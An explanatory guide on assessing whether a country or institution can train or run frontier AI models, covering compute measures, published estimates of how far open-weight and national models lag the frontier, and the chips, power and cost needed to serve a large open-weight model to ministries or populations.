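# How to Assess Which Countries and Institutions Can Train or Run Frontier AI

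## What is being assessed, and why running a model differs from training one

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models publicly known at a given date. A few companies in the United States and China build these models. Governments, universities and firms elsewhere want to know how much of the technology they could have under their own control, and officials who write export controls want to know the same about rivals. An assessment estimates what one such country or institution, called the actor, can do with the chips, money, staff and data available to it.

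Whether a country or institution has AI depends on what "having" means. A ministry that pays for a foreign chatbot has AI in some sense, and so does a university that runs a downloaded model on its own machines, but neither activity shows that the institution could build a model.

### How developers make a model and how people use it

A large language model is a network of simple processing nodes. Each weight is a number that sets how strongly one node influences another. The weights are random at the start of training. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over trillions of fragments produces weights that let the network generate useful text.

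That first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In post-training, developers then train the model further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training usually takes much less computing power than pre-training, but a great deal of skilled labour.

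Inference is using the finished model to get answers. The chips read the model's weights, which no longer change, and calculate a response. One answer takes little computation, but every question requires its own, and the amount has risen for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. An actor may therefore have enough chips to try a model out but far too few to offer it to a whole civil service.

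Training is a large one-time expense that produces a file of weights, and anyone who gets a copy of the file avoids that expense. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Most such releases leave out the training data and training software, so "open source" is usually the wrong name for them, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Users of a closed model never hold the weights, and instead send their questions to a service that the developer or a partner runs.

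The file can be very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese news site IT Home. Anyone may download the weights, but no single consumer graphics card can run the model.

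### What FLOP and H100-equivalents measure

Most of the calculations in training and inference can run in parallel. AI chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), are built for parallel calculation, which is why they far outperform ordinary processors at this work, according to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. "Compute" is the usual shorthand for computing power or the amount of calculation done with it.

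A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Analysts measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. For example, a US export rule of January 2025, since rescinded, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Nvidia's H100 chip has a rated speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Ten thousand H100s running at full rated speed would perform 10^19 FLOP per second and reach 10^26 FLOP after ten million seconds, or about 116 days. Real training runs take longer because chips achieve only part of their rated speed.

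Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to mean much, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total rated speed. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, counted them as 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 each. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

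The unit leaves out how much memory a chip has and how fast chips can pass data to one another, both of which matter greatly for a model spread across many chips. A figure can also refer to either the compute a developer uses or the compute it owns. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* separates the two because developers rent much of the compute they use. A fixed stock of compute also becomes a smaller share of the world's total each year. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the amount of new AI computing capacity sold worldwide doubles every nine months.

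### Five levels of capability

Countries usually control some layers of AI technology and depend on foreigners for others, a situation that CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls "partial sovereignty". For an assessment, it helps to separate five levels. The costs below are order-of-magnitude estimates, mostly from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Level | What it needs | Rough cost | Who can take it away |
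|---|---|---|---|
| Using a foreign model through a service | Internet access, an account, permission from the supplier and its government | Pay per use | The developer or its government, within days |
| Running an open-weight model on one's own chips | The weights, chips with enough memory, power, engineers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a national service | Nobody can recall the weights; chip suppliers can block replacements |
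| Adapting an open-weight model by post-training | The same, plus selected data and training specialists | Single-digit millions of dollars for a national-language model | The same suppliers; the original developer can also withhold its next model |
| Training a from-scratch model that matches an older frontier | A large cluster for weeks or months, a huge body of text, an experienced team | Depends on how old the frontier is | Chip suppliers or cloud providers, until training ends |
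| Training a from-scratch model that matches the current frontier | About 100,000 leading chips, 130 to 180 megawatts, top researchers | Hundreds of millions of dollars per model, on a cluster worth 3 to 5 billion | Chip suppliers and the governments that license them |

Using a service gives an actor immediate access to the strongest public models, with no chips and hardly any staff. The cost is also modest. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, ran its main set of tests in October, the ten best models cost between $0.96 and $13.04 per task. The weak point is that access can be withdrawn. Woodward and Rogoyski base their case on an event in June 2026, when a US export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer, and they note that China could restrict its own firms' models as well. The user's data also passes through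 somebody else's machines.

An actor that runs an open-weight model on its own chips avoids most of this. Tse and colleagues call such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Access to the download site is easier to restrict. In July 2026 there were reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep their own lawful copies of the weights and the machines to run them. Many countries lack such machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions in only 39 countries and GPUs in the cloud regions of only 30. They sorted countries into a "Compute North" with chips fit for training, a "Compute South" with chips fit for inference and a "Compute Desert" with neither. The count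 covers only public clouds, so a country in the "desert" may still have a university or military cluster. Gomes adds that countries without GPUs can download smaller models that work on ordinary servers. These models are useful, but they are not frontier models, so running them does not show that a country can run frontier AI.

Adapting a model by post-training can take very little effort or a great deal. At the low end is distillation, in which developers train one model on a stronger model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who got highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. At the high end is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI made from the earlier Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields and some changes to the network's design. Few ministries or universities could repeat that. Knowing that an actor can do post-training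 is therefore of little use without knowing how much it can do. Distillation also needs a stronger model to copy from and cannot advance the frontier by itself, and an actor that adapts other people's models has to wait for their next release.

Training a model from scratch removes that dependence, and the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on 2024 work by Anson Ho and colleagues, say that better methods alone halve the compute needed for a given performance roughly every eight months. They conclude that a determined state can always build "last year's model", but that model would still be expensive. If a frontier run costs $300 million, the same capability would cost about $106 million a year later and about $13 million after three years, leaving aside cheaper chips. A rich state could afford last year's model, while a university or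 a small country would have to settle for one several years older. These savings also depend on knowing the better methods, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers disclose little about how they make their most advanced models.

In December 2026 a country with enough inference chips could run Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model about three months behind the best public one, even if the best model it could train itself would be years behind. Lower running costs do not close that gap. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 system, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, but points out that being able to run someone else's model cheaply does not give a nation the capacity to train one.

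Matching the current frontier is harder still because the frontier keeps advancing. Woodward and Rogoyski, using figures from Epoch AI, report that the cost of the final training run for frontier models has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. They also report projections of one to three billion dollars per model by late 2027. If the growth described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) continues, the leading supercomputer in June 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. Money alone is not enough, since research staff account for a quarter to a half of development costs and much of their know-how is held within the leading companies. Even the leading countries, the United States and China, depend on foreign suppliers for advanced chipmaking.

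### Why "frontier-class" needs a date and a test

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the best public model and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, by the scores compared in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Two close rivals of Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, took second and third place in the November ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

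Such a list goes out of date fast. On 27 October Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a score combined from nine tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead a day later (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), and by 18 November three newer models had passed it. Claims about a single model's capability also go out of date. When Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December its weights and score were unchanged, but it was 93 days behind. Calling it "frontier-class" would have been accurate by the standard of 1 September, but not by that of December.

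The choice of test matters as much. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in its index on 27 October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its weights were not yet public; among models that people could download, the gap was 26 points. In the new version of the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done through a computer's command line. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard exam questions, it scored 37%, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. Which model ranks first also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own set of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology.

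A usable claim therefore names a level, a date and a test. An example is "Country X could, by June 2027, run a model for 10,000 officials that matches the best public model of 1 September 2026 on a stated index." The claim "Country X has frontier AI" is too vague to check because it gives no date or test.

### The order of work

1. Fix the level of capability, the date and the test. Every later number depends on them.
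2. Measure the lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in any model and its appearance in the model or country under study. This shows whether an open-weight model already meets the target, in which case the actor may not need to train anything.
3. Work out what it would take to run such a model for the intended number of users, and what it would take to train one. Training requirements follow from a formula that links a model's size and its data to total FLOP.
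4. Count the chips that the actor owns, rents or has smuggled in, convert them to H100-equivalents, and compare the result with the requirement. A range is more honest than a single figure, since owners seldom publish their stocks and smugglers never do.
5. Judge the people and institutions. A cluster without engineers who have trained large models before is a weak basis for a forecast, and so is a strong research group that has to queue for a few dozen chips.
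6. State a judgement for each level separately, with a probability or a plain word for confidence, and name the evidence that would change it. An assessor might be nearly certain that a country can run a given open-weight model, think it about as likely as not that the country could train one to match the frontier of three years ago, and put its chance of matching the current frontier close to zero.

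## Measuring how far a model or a country lags behind the frontier

Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier range from about two to ten months. Much of that variation comes from differences in method, so an assessor needs to know how an estimate was made before relying on it.

### The calculation

The assessor chooses a test that many models have taken under similar conditions, looks up the score of the model under study, and searches older results for the earliest model that scored at least as high. The lag is the difference between the two release dates:

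lag = D − T(S)

D is the release date of the model under study, S is its score, and T(S) is the date when any model first scored S or higher.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to Artificial Analysis results as they stood on 17 June 2026. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released a day earlier. It scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The earliest closed model at that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out on 5 March. The lag was therefore 103 days, or 3.4 months.

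For a country, S is the best score of any model made there, and the assessment date replaces D because a model falls further behind every day after its release. If a country's best model was released a year ago and was six months behind at the time, the country is now eighteen months behind.

### Why a time lag differs from a score gap

On the day GLM-5.2 scored 51, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2's lag can correctly be given as either 3.4 months or nine points. The 3.4 months is the time since the frontier first reached GLM-5.2's score, which matters to an official who wants to know how long a new capability stays with a few companies. A ministry choosing between the two models needs the nine-point gap, which measures the difference in their quality that day.

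Converting a gap in scores into a lag in months requires an assumption about how fast the frontier moves. Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fitting a statistical model to results from many benchmarks, which gives each AI model a single score on a scale that covers both older and newer models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An eight-point gap therefore equals about seven months of progress at the faster pace, or sixteen months at the slower one.

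A model can also be many months behind the frontier but score only slightly below it. GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 matched it about 14 months after that release. By then Claude 3 Opus, one of the leading closed models, was only about two points ahead of DeepSeek-V2.

Neither number shows whether a model can do a particular kind of damage. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of dated findings, Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. It did this while more than half a year behind the best closed models in cyber capability.

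### Estimates for open-weight models

The table gives the main estimates. Epoch AI produced most of them, but with several different designs.

| Estimate | Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average; 6 under a stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 |
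| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Same comparison | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ECI, a version of the index for cyber capability | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

For the October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI drew one curve for the best score of any model over time and another for the best open-weight score. It then averaged the horizontal distance between the curves across score levels. Epoch AI put the lag at "around 3 months", with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The curves met at one point in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model.

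For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May. It took the best open-weight model on that day and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. To judge significance, it randomly resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the ECI each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resamples.

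That rule is generous to open-weight models, which matters because single ECI scores are imprecise. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, five months older, and GPT-5.4, six weeks older, both scored within that range. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The six-month figure is closer to the result of the plain subtraction above and to the average score gap of 8 points, which equals about seven months at the frontier's recent pace.

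The rise in the estimated lag from about three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because the methods differ and the new figure lies within the old one's confidence interval.

The comparison of 17 benchmarks measured lags on each benchmark separately instead of using a combined index. It set a series of score thresholds on each one, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold was the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The result was based on about 110 such lags. On both the public and the private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

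### Why the estimates differ

Questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data by accident, and developers can also train for them on purpose. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily a developer can build practice tasks that closely mimic a public test. Private benchmarks, whose owners keep the questions secret, are harder to prepare for. Open-weight models tend to do worse on them than closed models do, and Epoch AI cites this as a reason its ECI-based estimate of the lag may be too short.

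The estimate of 8 to 10 months from private benchmarks may instead overstate the lag. Some of these benchmarks are only partly private. OpenAI had access to material from one of them, the mathematics test FrontierMath, which may have raised closed models' scores. Testers who want to keep their questions secret also often avoid Chinese developers' own services and run the models through other hosting companies, where faulty set-ups can lower the scores. Four months is therefore best treated as a low estimate of the lag in general ability in 2026, and ten months as a high one.

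The choice of benchmark can double the measured lag even when the starting point is the same. Measured by thresholds, open-weight models took 4.3 months to catch up with o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues used their own set of benchmarks for reasoning models and found that the gap closed only after 8.5 months, with DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025. New benchmarks can also rank old models unreliably. yaroslavvb scored every model since 2023 on the current version of the Artificial Analysis index, whose tasks are so hard that the earliest models cluster near the bottom. yaroslavvb removed Solar Mini, a small model, because the index would have ranked it as the leading open-weight model of early 2024, ahead of clearly stronger models.

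Cloutier and colleagues avoid that problem by dividing the history into three eras, each with its own tests, and they conclude that the time needed to catch up halves with every era. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months. The 17-benchmark comparison can still show a growing lag, because Cloutier and colleagues time only how long open-weight models take to reach the first leading model of an era. OpenAI and Anthropic meanwhile released a new model every 51 days on average, and the calculation leaves out those later models. An assessor who wants to know how far behind open-weight models are today should give more weight to measures that include them.

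All these figures measure past lags. The full lag for a capability is known only once an open-weight model reaches it, so a list of completed catch-ups leaves out every gap that is still open. In April 2024, such a list would have missed the largest gap of the period, because no Chinese model had yet matched GPT-4, which was then 13 months old. A day-by-day average partly corrects for this because the measured lag grows each day without a better release. Even so, a four-month lag does not mean that open-weight models will match today's best closed model in four months.

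Release dates also leave out the time a finished model spends inside a company. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also calculate that if Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before the company released Fable 5. If a Chinese developer published an equally strong model immediately after training it, the real gap would be almost four months longer than the release dates suggest. But open-weight developers also take time to prepare a release, so only the difference between the two delays counts. Some closed models are never released. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and it lists this as another reason its estimate may be too low. These limitations matter most when assessing what leading companies can do in private, and least when comparing what customers can get.

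### Estimates for countries

China has the longest record of measured lag. Epoch AI compared the best Chinese and US models for each day from 2023 to December 2025, treating scores within one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as equal. Every model at the frontier came from the United States. China lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. As of December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

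China's seven-month lag is twice Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate for open-weight models, although nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference comes from Meta's Llama models, which shortened the open-weight lag in 2024 but not China's. The China calculation also has a stricter rule for ties, and it averages over days, so the long time China took to match GPT-4 raises the average considerably. The two lags have since moved closer together. *The ATOM Report* (2026) shows the best Chinese open-weight models overtaking the best American ones in late 2024 and staying ahead, both in users' votes on the Arena website and on the Artificial Analysis index. A recent open-weight lag is therefore a reasonable estimate of China's, as long as the assessor checks for stronger closed Chinese models, such as some of Alibaba's.

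In Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, published in 2025, the company's AI Economy Institute covered more countries. It found that only seven had a model among the world's top 200, and it expressed the distance between each country's best model and the frontier in months. The United States, with GPT-5, defined the frontier. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gives the full table:

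| Country | Months behind the frontier |
|---|---|
| United States | 0 |
| China | 5.3 |
| South Korea | 5.9 |
| France | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 7.7 |
| Canada | 7.8 |
| Israel | 11.6 |

Microsoft's figure of 5.3 months for China is consistent with Epoch AI's average of seven, since Microsoft measured the lag at one point in time and Epoch AI averaged it over about three years. The Chinese model in the table was DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, according to CTech, an Israeli business news site. The 5.3 months is a gap in capability, expressed as time. It cannot be the difference between the release dates of the DeepSeek model and GPT-5, because DeepSeek released the first version of V3.1 two weeks after GPT-5 came out.

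Because the table stops at 200 models, a country whose best model ranks 201st looks the same as one that has never trained a model. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, is missing from the table, although its Technology Innovation Institute released the open-weight model Falcon-40B in 2023. A country can also drop out without its models getting any worse, because each new release from an American or Chinese company pushes older models down the ranking.

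Measuring a country's lag by its best model alone hides how many of its companies have models nearly as good. Israel's position depends on Jamba Large 1.7, from a single company, AI21 Labs. If that company had closed, Israel would soon have had no current model to assess. South Korea appears almost level with China on this measure, but in late 2025 Epoch AI's data had models from three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, within one ECI point of one another. China's lag would hardly have changed if one of them had closed.

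The table is also out of date. By April 2026 the frontier had moved about eight ECI points beyond GPT-5. If a country has released nothing stronger since Microsoft's report, its lag in December 2026 would be about a year longer than the one in the table.

Later editions report a different quantity, the share of working-age people who use AI. The January edition (Microsoft, 2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates first, at 64.0%, and the United States 24th, at 28.3%. In the May edition (Microsoft, 2026), the figures are 70.1% and 31.3%. A country can thus lead the world in using AI without having a model among the top 200, so usage figures are poor evidence of the ability to build one.

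### Checks before relying on a reported lag

The assessor should find out who ran the tests. Developers choose the settings for the scores they publish, and they benefit from high ones. For several of the 17 benchmarks above, including the widely quoted MMLU, the scores are largely self-reported. For others, such as the science test GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI ran every model itself under the same conditions. The assessor should have little confidence in a lag based on a developer's own scores until an outside tester has reproduced them.

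Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 without extended reasoning and 142.4 with it, a difference equal to almost four months of progress at the frontier. A comparison between an open-weight model with reasoning on and a closed model with it off could therefore hide a real lag of that size.

The "frontier" in a study may be an old model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that evaluate AI and found that the models they tested most often in early 2026 were GPT-4o and GPT-4. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o is almost 29 ECI points below GPT-5.5, from April 2026. A national model that matches GPT-4 in such a paper may therefore be years behind the frontier.

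The measured gap between open-weight and closed models can look too large if open-weight models are missing from the data, or too small if closed ones are. In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was because it did not yet have enough results to score two recent open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2.

The assessor also needs to know how the source assigns models to countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. Epoch AI listed DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom in the data behind its China estimate. One of those models, Gemini 3 Pro, scored higher than GPT-5.2. Counting it as British would have put the United Kingdom at the frontier instead of 7.7 months behind. Epoch AI listed the same model under the United States alone in its May 2026 data.

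Derived models raise the same problem on a larger scale. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) covers 1,981 open-weight models of US and Chinese origin. Of these, 189 are official releases from the original developers and 1,792 are other people's adaptations of existing models. The study assigns each adaptation to the country of its base model. A ranking by the developer's location would give a different answer. For example, Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1, a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1, would count as American rather than Chinese.

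Whether to count a model built on foreign weights depends on the capability being assessed. A strong model of this kind is good evidence of what a country can run or adapt. To measure what the country can train from scratch, the assessor should exclude that model and recalculate the lag from the best model that local developers trained from random weights. The developer's documentation usually names the base model. If it does not, and the model has the same number of layers, layer sizes and vocabulary as an earlier open-weight model, this suggests that the developer started from the earlier model's weights.

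## Checking whether an actor can run a frontier-class open-weight model

An actor can run an open-weight model if its chips have enough memory for all the weights and can produce text fast enough for the intended users. Some actors could have enough memory but still be far too slow. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a useful example because several hosting companies have published measurements from running it. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The memory figures also apply to its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its file is the same size, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

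### Memory

memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory for each user

A model's parameters are its weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them at 4 bits, or half a byte, each, so they take up 1.4 terabytes and would fit on 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits the same model would need 70 chips, so the assessor should first check the released model's precision, the number of bits per weight. It is listed on the model card, the developer's summary of the model. Compressing a model after training can make it less accurate, but according to the *Kimi K3* card, Moonshot AI had already trained the model to work with 4-bit weights.

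The real file is somewhat larger, with a measured size of 1.56 terabytes according to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). It is larger because each block of weights comes with a scaling factor, and because Moonshot left some parts, including the attention layers and the image encoder, at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. At that size, the minimum is 20 H100s.

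AI servers usually hold eight chips. Hyperstack needed four servers to run the model, although three, with 1.92 terabytes of memory in total, ought to be enough. Its software splits every layer into equal slices, one per chip, and the number of slices has to divide both the model's 96 attention heads and its layer width of 7,168. Sixteen chips satisfy that rule but have too little memory, and the next number that works is 32. Lambda, another cloud company, gave each of two servers a different set of layers, which relaxes the rule. Three H100 servers might work that way, but with little memory to spare.

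| Hardware | Total memory | Can it run Kimi K3? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B200 | 1.54 TB | No, the weights alone are slightly too large |
| 24 H100 | 1.92 TB | Perhaps, with layers divided between servers |
| 16 H200 | 2.26 TB | Yes, but slowly |
| 8 B300 | 2.30 TB | Yes |
| 32 H100 | 2.56 TB | Yes, with little room for long texts |
| 16 B200 | 3.07 TB | Yes |

Working memory holds intermediate results for the text the model has read and written so far. Its size depends on the number of tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers need more memory for each extra token, and the rest keep a record of fixed size. Even so, Hyperstack's 32 chips had room for only 140,352 tokens across all users. The server accepted up to 49 requests at once, which would leave each with fewer than 2,900 tokens. A text at the model's full million-token limit would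 not have fitted, although Hyperstack advertises that limit on this cluster.

### Why active parameters set the speed but not the memory

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks, called experts, and a router picks 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are active for any one token. Each active parameter takes about two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition, so a token takes about 208 billion FLOP. An H100 running at its full rated speed of 10^15 FLOP per second could process about 4,800 tokens per second, compared with about 180 if every parameter were active.

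All 896 experts still have to stay in the chips' memory, because the next token may need a different 16 and loading them from disk each time would be far too slow. An assessor who put only the active parameters into the memory formula would get 52 gigabytes and wrongly conclude that Kimi K3 fits on a single H100.

Real speeds are much lower than theoretical ones because the chips spend much of their time fetching weights and exchanging data. Serving many users at once is more efficient because the chips can fetch a weight once and apply it to many users' tokens. In tests by OpenZeka, one server with eight B300s gave a single user 101 tokens per second. With 64 users, each got 27 tokens per second, but the total speed was 17 times as high.

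Published speeds are often measured with a single user under ideal conditions. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports up to 370 tokens per second for one user on 16 chips. That setup included a small draft model that guesses several tokens ahead for Kimi K3 to check, and without it the speed was 118 tokens per second. OpenZeka found that a draft model nearly doubled the speed for one user, but with 64 users it cut each user's speed from 27 to 11 tokens per second.

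### From one copy to a ministry, an army or a population

Measurements with many users at once are a better basis for planning. Umans, a small, self-funded hosting company, reports such tests in *Kimi K3 from day zero* (2026). On two B300 servers with 16 chips in all, it handled 64 simultaneous requests and produced 1,163 tokens of output per second. Each request had 8,192 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, roughly the size of a question about a long document.

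If an official asks 20 such questions in an eight-hour day, the answers total 20,000 tokens, an average of 0.7 per second. A ministry of 10,000 such officials then needs about 6,900 tokens per second, or six pairs of servers. The table extends the calculation to other users. The power column assumes 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, in line with the 130 to 180 megawatts needed for a cluster of 100,000 chips. The rent assumes $2.26 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the range in SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*.

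| Use | B300 chips | Power | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry: 10,000 people, 20 answers a day each | 96 | 0.12–0.17 MW | $1.9–2.5 million |
| Army: 200,000 people, 20 answers a day each | 1,900 | 2.5–3.5 MW | $38–50 million |
| Population: 10 million people, 5 answers a day each | 24,000 | 31–43 MW | $470–630 million |
| Ministry: 10,000 people, each with one agent working all day | 2,500 | 3.3–4.5 MW | $50–66 million |

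The last row shows how much agents change the result. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, such as writing and testing software. At the speed Umans measured, an agent that never pauses writes about 520,000 tokens in eight hours, the same amount that 26 officials receive in answers. Real agents pause while other programs run and reuse much of their earlier text, so 2,500 chips is probably too high an estimate for ordinary office work, but it would be too low if each official ran several agents at once.

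The other rows are more likely to be too low. They are based on constant demand throughout the day and include no spare servers for busy hours or breakdowns. Kimi K3 also reasons before every answer, and the reasoning counts as output. If an average answer took 5,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the ministry could need up to five times as many chips. However, a real service would save work by keeping stored text, which Umans cleared before each round of tests.

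Faster answers also take more chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, found that a B300 processed a total of 7,855 tokens per second when each user received 30 per second, but only 2,027 when each user received 200. These totals include input tokens, most of which come from stored text, so they are not comparable with Umans' 1,163.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Some of that drop comes from competition between sellers, which does not reduce the number of chips an actor needs. Demand for tokens also appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so chips may not be available to an actor that plans to rent them in a year's time.

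### How soon frontier performance reaches a home computer

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 would need 49 of these cards for its weights alone. A single card can hold at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and fewer in practice because running the model also takes working memory.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models small enough to run on one such card, which then cost under $2,500, matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on the science test GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to reach that level, had done so seven months earlier.

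The figure needs some caution because Epoch AI had published no newer estimate by the end of October 2026. A practitioner's forecast implies a longer lag. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects one RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already more than three months behind the best closed model at release, so the total lag would be close to two years.

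Small models' best benchmark scores also tend to overstate their ability. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, and its data contain examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scored 19 points higher than GPT-4o on the Artificial Analysis index, but users comparing answers on the Arena website rated it slightly lower. Small models also store fewer facts because they have fewer weights. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond (61% against 60%) but scored well below it on MMLU-Pro (52% against 77%), which covers many more subjects. An assessor should therefore not conclude that a country can run frontier AI just because it has many gaming cards, even if a small model that runs on them matches a frontier model on one benchmark.

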